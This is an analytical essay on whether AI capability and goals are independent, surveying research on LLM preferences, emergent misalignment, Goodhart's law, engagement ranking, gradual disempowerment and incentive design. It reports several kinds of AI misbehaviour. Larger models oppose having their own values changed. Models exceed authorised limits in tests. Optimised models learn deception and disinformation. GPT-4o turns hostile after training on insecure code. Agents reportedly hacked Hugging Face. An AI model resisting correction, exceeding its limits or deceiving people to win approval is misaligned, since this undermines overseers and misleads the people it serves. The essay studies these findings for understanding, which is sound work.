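The part about human text is a better argument against practical independence, because it gives a reason to expect LLMs to have values that resemble ours. But people also write about fraud and war, and a network cannot predict those texts well without learning how people plan and carry out such acts. Developers also reward LLMs for finishing tasks, which can favour steps that few writers would recommend. After hundreds of AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it is hard to believe that such systems take only steps that people with ordinary morals would find plausible, even if Heylighen's own example is far-fetched.

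Heylighen also uses the frame problem to argue against instrumental convergence. An agent that tried to remove every possible obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for endless obstacles such as hurricanes, rust and termites, and each remedy might create new problems. This shows that no agent could fully carry out such a plan. But people have often seized power without a complete list of obstacles, and an AI system could do great harm with a plan that was merely good enough.

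### Why some goals are easier to learn

Jessica Taylor gives a simpler example of how learning can favour certain values. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to beat the video game Minecraft. Taylor says the obvious method, rewarding the agent only when it beats the game, fails in practice. It works better to reward the agent for things that are useful along the way, such as exploring and collecting resources. Researchers call this *reward shaping*.

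Suppose winning a game takes ten steps in the right order, and an untrained agent gets each step right one time in ten. It will win about once in ten billion games, so if it is rewarded only for winning, it will almost never get a reward to learn from. If it is also rewarded for each correct step, it will usually earn its first reward within a few dozen attempts. The agent most likely to win is therefore one that its developer also rewarded for things other than winning.

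Taylor infers that reinforcement learning is not an orthogonal way of building agents, because some reward functions produce more capable agents than others. She thinks the same is true of almost every method. Evolution may be an example of a non-orthogonal method, since people want food, company and status, but few want as many descendants as possible. She allows that some other design might be orthogonal.

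Her example is an illustration, not an experiment, and what a developer rewards may differ from what the agent comes to want. The example is also consistent with the orthogonality thesis. A developer could use shaped rewards at first and later reward only winning, and an agent that planned well enough would explore because exploring helps it win. But the example does challenge the idea that intelligence and goals are independent in practice. If training for ability works best when it rewards exploring and acquiring resources, capable agents may be more likely to want those things for their own sake. That would not be reassuring, because a desire for resources is one of the tendencies people fear in a powerful machine.

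In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that keeping goals separate from the rest of an agent takes too much computation. In a fully separable agent, one part predicts what each action would lead to, another searches for plans, and a third scores the results. An engineer could replace the third part and leave the others alone. But if the agent chooses among 10 actions and plans 6 steps ahead, it has a million sequences to compare every time it acts. Training a network to go straight from a situation to an action takes much less computation, but the actions it learns for one goal may not suit another. The agent can save more computation by learning only facts that affect its reward, but then it will lack the facts that another goal would require.

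A later version of *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes the claim that an agent can be designed for any goal from the claim that a finished agent can be switched between goals. Millidge disputes only the second, which is close to the claim that goals are exchangeable. One reader replied that the first claim had always been the core of the orthogonality thesis. Millidge agreed that he needed another name for his topic and suggested "well factoredness".

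Generality now looks easier to achieve than Millidge expected, since a single LLM can write an essay or translate a document on request. But an LLM that switches tasks may have the same final goal in both, or no final goal. Another reader thought LLMs could pursue any goal that a human might plausibly have, which would exclude maximizing paperclips but include many terrible goals. A third reader concluded, in line with Taylor's example, that systems could become harder to align as developers train them to plan further ahead. If agents most easily acquire goals close to their training, a system trained on conversation will take readily to friendly talk, and one trained to win long games will take readily to seeking power.

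### Competition between agents

Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves. If the copies varied, those that spread fastest would become common whether or not they were useful to people, and they might compete with us for electricity. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that competition would favour intelligence itself as a goal.

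The essay accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it. But it argues that an agent that improves itself and competes with others is unlikely to keep a thin goal, such as making paperclips, that it happened to acquire in training. To keep the goal, the agent would have to keep working out what "paperclip" means as its picture of the world changes, refuse improvements to its own motives, and treat the goal as final even after learning that it was an accident. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would not have to do any of this.

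Even a small disadvantage could matter if the competition went on long enough. Suppose the two kinds of agent start out equally common, and the paperclip makers grow 1% less than their rivals in each round. After 500 rounds they would make up less than 1% of the population. But this assumes that the competition has many rounds. An agent that gains control early can keep its goal, however inefficient. The essay calls this the strongest objection and replies that even an agent without rivals would have to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for threats. Those tasks would give it a reason to use a great deal of intelligence, but it would not have to value intelligence for its own sake.

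The essay's best evidence comes from humans. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley, and they went on to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The essay takes this as a sign that goals broaden as intelligence grows. But people still want food and sex, as the essay admits, so the old goals have survived alongside the new ones.

Commenters raised several objections. One pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever, and suggested that large numbers of simple agents that copy themselves quickly might beat a few brilliant ones. Another observed that intelligence can increase in endless ways, such as through different branches of mathematics, so an agent that valued intelligence would still have to choose among very different futures. A third said that the orthogonality thesis, even in its strong form, is about what someone with a deep understanding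 of minds could build. This commenter added that nobody who holds the thesis thinks all goals are equally likely to arise under competition, an idea the commenter called "trivially false".

That last objection seems right, so the essay is really about practical independence. Miller and colleagues also expected competition to make agents' goals more alike, but through bargaining. The essay lists findings that would count against its view, such as agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beating intelligence-seeking agents in complex environments, but it reports no experiments that test for them. Its argument makes it plausible that competition would change agents' goals to some extent, but gives much weaker support to the claim that all the winners would end up valuing intelligence above everything else.

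### Whether larger models have more coherent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for values in trained LLMs by asking them to choose between possible outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each of 23 LLMs two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, because some LLMs tend to choose whichever option comes first.

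They then fitted a utility function to each LLM's choices. Because an LLM may answer the same question differently on different occasions, the method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the LLM chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the LLM should choose *x* about 84% of the time. When one set of numbers predicts nearly all the choices, the preferences are coherent.

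The larger models' preferences were more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles, in which an LLM prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. An LLM that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

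Larger models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues favour the explanation that the models learned from much the same text. But greater ability might itself make some values more likely, which would be evidence against practical independence. To test this, someone would have to train equally capable models on very different texts and compare their preferences.

The shared values were not all good. The larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, but also more opposed to having their own values changed. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They got these figures by fitting curves to many separate choices, not by asking GPT-4o for an exchange rate. GPT-4o may deny having such a preference when someone asks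 it directly.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that finding a utility function for a fixed set of choices is too easy. If an LLM really prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer the first after that outcome is improved. To test this, they rewrote 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* as ladders of seven versions, from worst to best. One ladder might run from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and counted the pairs of ladder and statement in which the ladder's results never got worse as the outcome got better.

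Three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave these results:

| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering made all three models more coherent, but the largest model was less coherent than the middle one. The smallest model with reasoning was more coherent than the largest without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent LLMs are, and that coherence does not simply increase with ability.

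The test is demanding because a single small dip counts as a failure. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 90% chance of going the right way, only 53% of ladders would pass. The test is also lenient in one respect, because an LLM that rejected all seven versions every time would pass, since its results would never get worse. Other LLMs wrote the ladders and checked their order, although people reviewed them too. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the comparison between models, which all faced the same ladders. That comparison weakens the claim that more capable models have more definite values.

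### Whether stated preferences affect what models do

A preference that appears only when someone asks about it is hardly a goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether LLMs work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first repeated the choice experiment with seven LLMs and again found coherent rankings. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

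Each LLM then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese, doing each task twice. The instructions described the task as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. The LLM had ranked this outcome high in one case and low in the other. Three other LLMs compared the two pieces without knowing which was which. In 8,400 comparisons, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of those that did not end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance.

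This was not because the models were already doing their best or because the judges could not tell good work from bad. When the instructions simply urged the LLM to do well, its work won 76.8% of the time. When they called it "world-class" instead of "skilled", its work won 61.2% of the time. When success would benefit a plainly harmful cause, its work won only 40.5% of the time against work written with no cause attached.

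LLMs could still have values despite the null result. An LLM might not believe that the sponsor exists, or it might work equally hard for every client, as a conscientious translator does whether or not she likes the book. Zhou and Ackerman mention another study in which LLMs' preferences did match their donation advice and their refusals. Their result therefore shows that these preferences do not act as general incentives, but leaves open whether they affect particular decisions.

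The similar preferences that *Utility Engineering* found among larger models are evidence against practical independence only if they are final goals, or at least influence what the models do. An LLM could instead have learned which answer people would expect, just as it has learned the capital of France. The open-ended questions about paintings do not settle this, because they are another way of asking the LLM what it prefers.

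### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training an LLM on one bad habit can change how it behaves in general. They further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which it answered requests for code with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. Afterwards it gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the time on a set the researchers had selected. They called this *emergent misalignment*, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

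In a control experiment, the requests in the training examples said that the insecure code was for a computer security class. GPT-4o learned to write the same code but did not become hostile elsewhere. This suggests that in the original experiment the model was learning what sort of character would secretly give people bad code. An LLM's training text contains many such characters, and they tend to be bad in other ways too.

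Others have reproduced the effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment in which Meta's Llama-3.3-70B received extra training on risky financial material. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The experimenters then took a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty from the original model and added it to the altered model's activity. Two versions of this method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, higher than before the extra training, but reduced misaligned answers only to 24.2% and 20.8%.

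Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, find that the damage from narrow training is broad but uneven, with some questions bringing out much worse answers than others. They could predict which questions would do this from the model's internal activity before that training, so the pattern depends partly on what the model was already like. They also varied how the training proceeded, but found no strong example of a version that taught the narrow task equally well and left the model better behaved elsewhere.

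These experiments support the orthogonality thesis within a limited range. A little extra training probably changes an LLM's knowledge very little, yet it can turn a mostly helpful system into one that is often hostile. The values an LLM absorbs can therefore be fragile, which is missing from Heylighen's argument about human text. Texts contain bad characters as well as good ones, and brief training can change which of them an LLM resembles.

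The evidence on whether goals are exchangeable is mixed. Trainers can shift an LLM's values without building a new model, and adding a pattern for honesty partly reverses the shift. But they could not change one habit without changing others, because the habits seem to be linked. This gives some reason for hope, since training one good habit might improve others, but these experiments do not test that.

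### Whether more capable models behave better

Heylighen expects LLMs to become better at moral reasoning as their general reasoning improves. Part of his evidence is Takemoto's *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares LLMs with people on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Larger models came closer to human judgements, and their results varied less between models. Models that reasoned at length came closer still. But the improvement with size was slow, and a substantial gain would take a model at least ten times as large.

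This is limited evidence against practical independence. But an LLM that matches the average human judgement can still be wrong, because people's judgements about whom to spare can be prejudiced. An LLM can also predict what most people would say about a car accident without using that prediction to guide its own actions.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how capable models go wrong when they do. A model might make the same mistake every time, as one would expect if it were pursuing the wrong goal. Or its mistakes might differ from one attempt to the next and serve no goal at all. To tell these apart, Hägele and colleagues gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

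error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always picks the same wrong option scores 0, and one whose mistakes are purely random scores 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were, even across attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. They therefore expect future AI systems to cause something like industrial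 accidents more often than they steadily pursue a bad goal.

Their measure is a fraction, however, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a total error of 100, with 40 from variance, and a larger one has a total error of 20, with 15 from variance. Error-incoherence has risen from 0.40 to 0.75, even though random error has fallen from 40 to 15 and bias from 60 to 5. For someone worried about a bad goal, it matters whether the remaining bias could do serious harm.

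The measure also needs a known right answer, so it can detect a goal only if the goal makes the model do badly on the test. And it counts ordinary misconceptions as bias, such as always getting the same chemistry fact wrong. The study is good evidence that difficult tasks make models erratic, but weaker evidence about final goals. It also tested models from 2025, which couldn't work on their own for as long as current AI systems can. Still, its results suggest that models don't become single-minded merely by becoming more capable.

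A developer's own safety tests can also leave a model's goals unclear. Suppose tests show that a very capable model does not reliably stay within its authorised limits, and its developer decides not to release it. The model might have a bad final goal, or it might have exceeded its authority simply to finish the task it was given. The result would be a reason not to count on greater ability to make models respect limits, though it would not show that more capable models are generally worse.

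Such a decision would be a form of selection. If developers consistently hold back models that behave badly in tests, most of the capable models in public use may have acceptable goals, just as most strong chess engines play to win. Developers' choices about what to release would then make practical independence false for those models. But tests select only for how a model behaves during testing, so a model with a bad goal could still pass if that goal gave it no reason to misbehave then.

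## How a society's rewards set the goals it pursues

Societies select for certain behaviour in people and organisations, much as developers select for certain behaviour in AI systems when they decide which ones to release. Employers, customers, voters and funding bodies reward what they can see or count, and people respond by producing more of it. This arrangement is a *reward loop*.

### The Hanoi rat bounty

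*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells a case from French-ruled Vietnam, where the authorities in Hanoi offered a bounty to get rid of the city's rats. They paid for tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers realised that a live rat without a tail was worth more to them than a dead one, because it could breed. They cut off the rats' tails, let the rats go, and later collected bounties on the offspring too. The officials could no longer tell from the number of tails how many rats had died.

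The loop starts when someone chooses a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, and attaches a reward to it. People then change what they do to earn the reward, and the proxy becomes a worse measure of what it stood for. This last step happens only if people can raise the proxy without producing the real thing. A baker whose customers eat the bread they buy has few ways to earn more from them except by baking bread they like.

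### Professed goals and selected goals

A society *professes* the goals in its laws, speeches and mission statements, but a reward loop *selects for* whatever brings in more of the reward. Hanoi's officials professed the goal of fewer rats, and they did want that, but the bounty they paid for rat tails selected for tails. Nobody wanted tails for their own sake, and the catchers supplied them for the money.

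Science has a similar problem, according to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Universities say they want knowledge, but if they judge researchers by how many papers they publish, a researcher gains more from splitting one finding into several thin papers than from spending years on a comprehensive account. This can happen even if everyone involved sincerely cares about knowledge, because researchers who don't split their findings may lose their jobs to those who do.

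We can't infer what a society's loops select for from its behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already rules this out for a single person, and societies add further complications. Much of what a society does, such as making traffic noise, is a side effect that nobody rewards. Loops also conflict with each other. If a hospital pays its surgeons for each operation and its managers for cutting costs, we can't infer either incentive from the number of operations.

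A society's rule for handing out rewards is good evidence of the goals it pursues, and so are the effects of changing that rule. Suppose some universities stopped rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish. If thin papers then became rarer there than elsewhere, the old rule had probably been selecting for them. This test works whether or not a society is an agent with goals of its own.

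### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know *Goodhart's law* in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Campbell's law*, the psychologist Donald Campbell made much the same point about social statistics and added that using an indicator to make decisions also tends to corrupt the activity it is meant to measure. For example, if officials judge schools by exam results, teachers will drill pupils for the exam. The results then measure pupils' understanding less accurately, and the pupils may also understand less.

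Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which selecting for a proxy can go wrong.

- **Regressional.** The proxy is imperfect, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing errors that happened to be favourable. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will get players who are less good than their height suggests.
- **Extremal.** The proxy tracks the goal over the usual range, but strong selection goes beyond that range. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, uses the example of taste. Sweetness was a fair guide to nourishment for our ancestors, but the tastiest things people can now make are unhealthy.
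- **Causal.** The proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Children with many books at home may read well mainly because their parents do, in which case posting books to every home will have little effect.
- **Adversarial.** People with different goals exploit the proxy, as the rat catchers did.

Several of these often occur together. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as the easiest to deal with, because one can estimate how much of a high score is error and discount it. The extremal kind is harder to foresee, because the proxy may work well until selection becomes strong enough and then fail with little warning.

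*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional category doesn't seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection has some merit, because in the simplest regressional case the connection between proxy and goal doesn't collapse.

### How much of a high score is real

Suppose each of many candidates has a true value V and a measurement error X, and the observed score is M = V + X. V and X are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variation in scores then comes from true value and half from error, so the best estimate of a candidate's true value is half the score:

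E[V | M = *m*] = *m* / 2

A score of 2 predicts a true value of 1, and a score of 6 predicts 3. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), the genuine share of a selected gain in this kind of model equals the square of the correlation between proxy and goal, however strong the selection. Here that share is one half. The rest is luck, although the paper calls it "pure gaming", since nobody in this model is gaming the proxy.

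The highest scorer among 100 candidates will on average score about 3.5 and have a true value of about 1.8. The highest scorer among a million will on average score about 6.9 and have a true value of about 3.4. Searching more candidates therefore widens the gap between score and true value, but it still finds better candidates. An employer who understood this could halve every score to estimate true value and still choose the highest scorer.

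This no longer works if the error has *heavy tails*, with very large errors far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose a foundation funds clinics based on how many patients they report curing. Most reports are off by a few patients, but occasionally a clerk types two extra zeros. If the foundation compares ten clinics, it will probably pick a good one. If it compares a hundred thousand, the clinics at the top of its list will be there because of typing mistakes, and they will be about average at curing patients.

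The table below compares two kinds of error when the true values are normally distributed. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle.

| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

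When errors are heavy-tailed, a candidate who scores 6 is likely to be worse than one who scores 3, because a score of 6 is nearly always the result of a large error. A true value of 6 or more occurs about once in a billion candidates, while an error that large occurs about once in 200.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Suppose someone accepts only candidates whose measured value is above a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. If the measurement errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of the accepted candidates falls back toward the average of the whole pool. If the errors have light enough tails, as in a bell curve, and true value has no upper limit, that average rises without limit.

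El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly show that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which true value has the heavier tail. If a few clinics cured a thousand times as many patients as the others, and reporting mistakes were never that large, the foundation would do well to rely on the reports.

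When error and true value are independent, raising the threshold can't make the accepted candidates worse on average than the whole pool. But real rewards can select candidates who are worse than average, because effort is limited. A teacher who spends an hour on exam tricks has an hour less to explain the subject, so the same choice can raise the score and lower the true value. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

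To test how heavy the tails are in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, programs that stand in for human judges when developers train language models. The reward models' scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. The researchers warn that other sources of reward may differ.

### What ranking by engagement selected for on Twitter

Social media companies want to show posts that their users value, but it is much easier to measure what users click on. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested what this ranking selected for.

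In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from people's choices about whom to follow. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and judged what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis methods in advance.

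The table gives the main effects of Twitter's ranking compared with the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
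| Reader's view of own political side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet chosen by the algorithm was angrier than about 68% of the newest tweets. The other effects are mostly smaller. Readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, since a platform wants people to come back.

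Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so their behavior suggested that they preferred the ranked tweets. When asked, however, people said they preferred them only slightly overall and disliked the algorithm's choice of political tweets. This is good evidence that engagement is a poor proxy for what people say they want to read about politics, but it doesn't show that the ranking served them badly in general.

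What people say they want is also only a proxy. Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets for each person by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than those Twitter had chosen, mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection. The new ranking drew on only about twenty tweets per person, so a platform with many more might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome.

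The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, unlike people scrolling normally. Their feelings right after reading may not have lasted. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

Neither study measured the whole feedback loop. If angry tweets reach more people, writers have a reason to write more of them, and unranked tweets will get angrier too. Comparing ranked with unranked tweets would miss that change, so the long-term effect on what people write could be larger than the audit suggests.

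### Stronger and cheaper search

AI systems can search much harder than people for whatever scores well. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over an audience in simulations of sales, elections and social media. In the sales simulation, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the elections, vote share rose by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

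The last figure is hard to judge without the starting level, since a rise from 1% of posts to 2.9% and a rise from 20% to 58% are both increases of 190%. Simulated audiences may also be easier or harder to fool than real ones. Still, nobody asked the models to deceive. They learned to do it because deception came with approval, so a company could end up with a dishonest sales system without intending to.

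AI also makes it easier for researchers to try many versions of a method and report only the best result, a practice described in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026). Suppose the versions are equally good and their results vary by luck, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 10 will look about 1.5 points better than it is, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2 points better. If AI lets researchers try 1,000 versions instead of 10, published results will look better even though the methods are no better. AI could also rerun other people's tests and show which results were due to luck, but only if someone rewards that work.

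A proxy that does good when a weak agent pursues it may do great harm when a more capable one does. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this in a mathematical model. Unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it will cause a catastrophe. But even a crude proxy can improve on the present if the agent's abilities are limited enough. The theorem depends on the model's assumptions, but it gives a reason not to trust a measure just because it has worked in the past. A target that improved hospitals when busy managers pursued it might do damage once an AI system could test millions of ways of meeting it.

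### When institutions no longer need people

Institutions have an incentive to serve the people they depend on. An employer who treats workers badly may lose them, and a government that impoverishes its citizens collects less tax. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken these incentives. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, economies, cultures and states would depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. People would also lose deliberate control over these systems, for instance as voters and consumers. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI system trying to seize power.

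A state funded mainly by income tax collects more when its people are healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from data centres instead, the wish to raise revenue would favour power stations over schools. Officials would not have to become more callous for this to happen, but those who still argued for schools would find it harder to get them funded.

Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it, so depending on AI isn't enough by itself. A milder form of the problem could come earlier. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If these teams work more cheaply but express human values less faithfully, important work could move away from those values while people are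 still doing part of it.

The most detailed criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. It grants that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive and may become more dangerous without this constraint. But it argues that even if wages disappear, people will still own capital and can tax whatever AI systems earn. Their spending will still influence which culture succeeds, and they will tend to copy people who visibly flourish rather than those whom AI has exploited. It also doubts that the heads of a few governments and AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them.

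The critic therefore thinks the most convincing scenarios either require *misaligned* AI (AI whose goals differ from what people intended) or leave power with a small group. The notes include a guess that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Even if this is right, most people have little reason for comfort, because they own little capital and run neither a government nor an AI company.

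Kulveit answers such objections in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. When he says that people may lose economic power, others reply that the state will redistribute wealth, and when he says that the state may stop serving citizens, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will prevent it. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but it relies on another institution that will also need people less. The critic's argument has this weakness, because people's cultural influence is supposed to come from their wealth, which depends on a state that protects property and collects taxes. But institutions can also support each other, since a state that still serves its citizens can protect their wealth, and wealthy citizens can defend that state. Kulveit shows how one institution's failure could spread to others, but not that the first failure is likely.

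His other reply is that large companies and governments will probably build the most capable AI systems, so even aligned systems may serve those institutions rather than individual citizens. Every citizen will have a powerful AI adviser of their own only if someone arranges for it.

Even this might not be enough. In *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a reply from the paper's side says the disagreement is about whether cooperation problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent. Brilliant AI diplomats for several states in an arms race might negotiate an end to it, or each might try to be the first to make a threat it could not take back. Miller and colleagues' two bargainers failed this way when both made themselves unwilling to compromise.

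Some people doubt that losing power would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that well-aligned AI might make better decisions than people, who are often selfish and incompetent. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett compared humanity to the aristocracy, which lost influence through the industrial revolution, a change most people don't regard as bad. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who also needed food and safety, and the new order had plenty of reasons to provide both. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would do as well under institutions that did not need them.

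Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as people organising against a technology or governments restricting it. What people expect can also change what happens. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread fear of powerlessness could lead people to resist AI long before they had lost control. The resulting conflict could itself be very disruptive, so Jedlička doesn't conclude that the future is safe.

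He is right that any forecast should account for opposition, but the strength of that opposition may depend on the same loops. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI could do their jobs, they would have to rely on votes, courts or force. The critic suggests that people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have AI to help them. They may well understand it better by then, but they could also have less power to act.

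## Designing rewards for behaviour that people value

Teachers who are paid for exam results have a reason to drill pupils for the exam and neglect what it cannot test, such as curiosity. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how strong a reward should be when an employer can measure only part of what it values, and found that it is sometimes best to pay no bonus.

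### Weakening the incentive

Suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours a week on tested skills and t₂ hours on encouraging independent thought. The school sees only the test results, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is luck. It pays a wage of

w = αx + β

where β is a fixed amount and α is the bonus for each point. Nothing in the wage depends on t₂, because the school cannot observe it.

In the simplest version of the model, both kinds of work are equally tiring. The teacher likes the job enough to work 40 hours without a bonus, and will divide those hours as the school asks. But even a tiny bonus makes an hour of test preparation pay better than an hour of anything else, so the teacher does only test preparation. Suppose the value to pupils is √(t₁ × t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the hours spent on each kind of work, so teaching that lacks one of them is worth nothing. With a fixed wage and 20 hours on each, the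 value is 20. With a bonus, the teacher might work 50 hours, but the value would be 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best whenever the unmeasured task is essential in this way, even if the employee does not mind taking risks.

Most jobs are less extreme. Suppose each extra hour on tested skills takes *k* hours away from the unmeasured work, and an extra hour is worth B₁ if the teacher spends it on tested skills and B₂ if not. If the tests are perfectly accurate, the best bonus is

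α = B₁ − *k* × B₂

With B₁ = 10 and B₂ = 12, the best bonus is 10 if the two kinds of work don't compete, 4 if *k* is one half, and −2 if *k* is 1. A negative bonus would pay teachers for bad results, which they could easily produce on purpose, so the school should pay no bonus in that last case. But *k* can also be negative, because teaching one skill may make the other easier to teach. If *k* is minus one half, the best bonus is 16, more than the tested skill is worth by itself. If employees dislike risk, luck in the results is a reason to make bonuses smaller.

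An employer can also separate the tasks, for example by having one teacher cover tested skills for a large bonus while another teaches discussion for a fixed wage. Alternatively, it can make workers the owners of whatever is hard to value. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, managers of restaurants owned by McDonald's or Burger King typically got no explicit incentive pay, while franchisees, who ran their own restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales. A franchisee who let the restaurant run down to raise this month's sales would bear the loss later, but a manager on commission would not. This pattern fits the model but is not a test of it.

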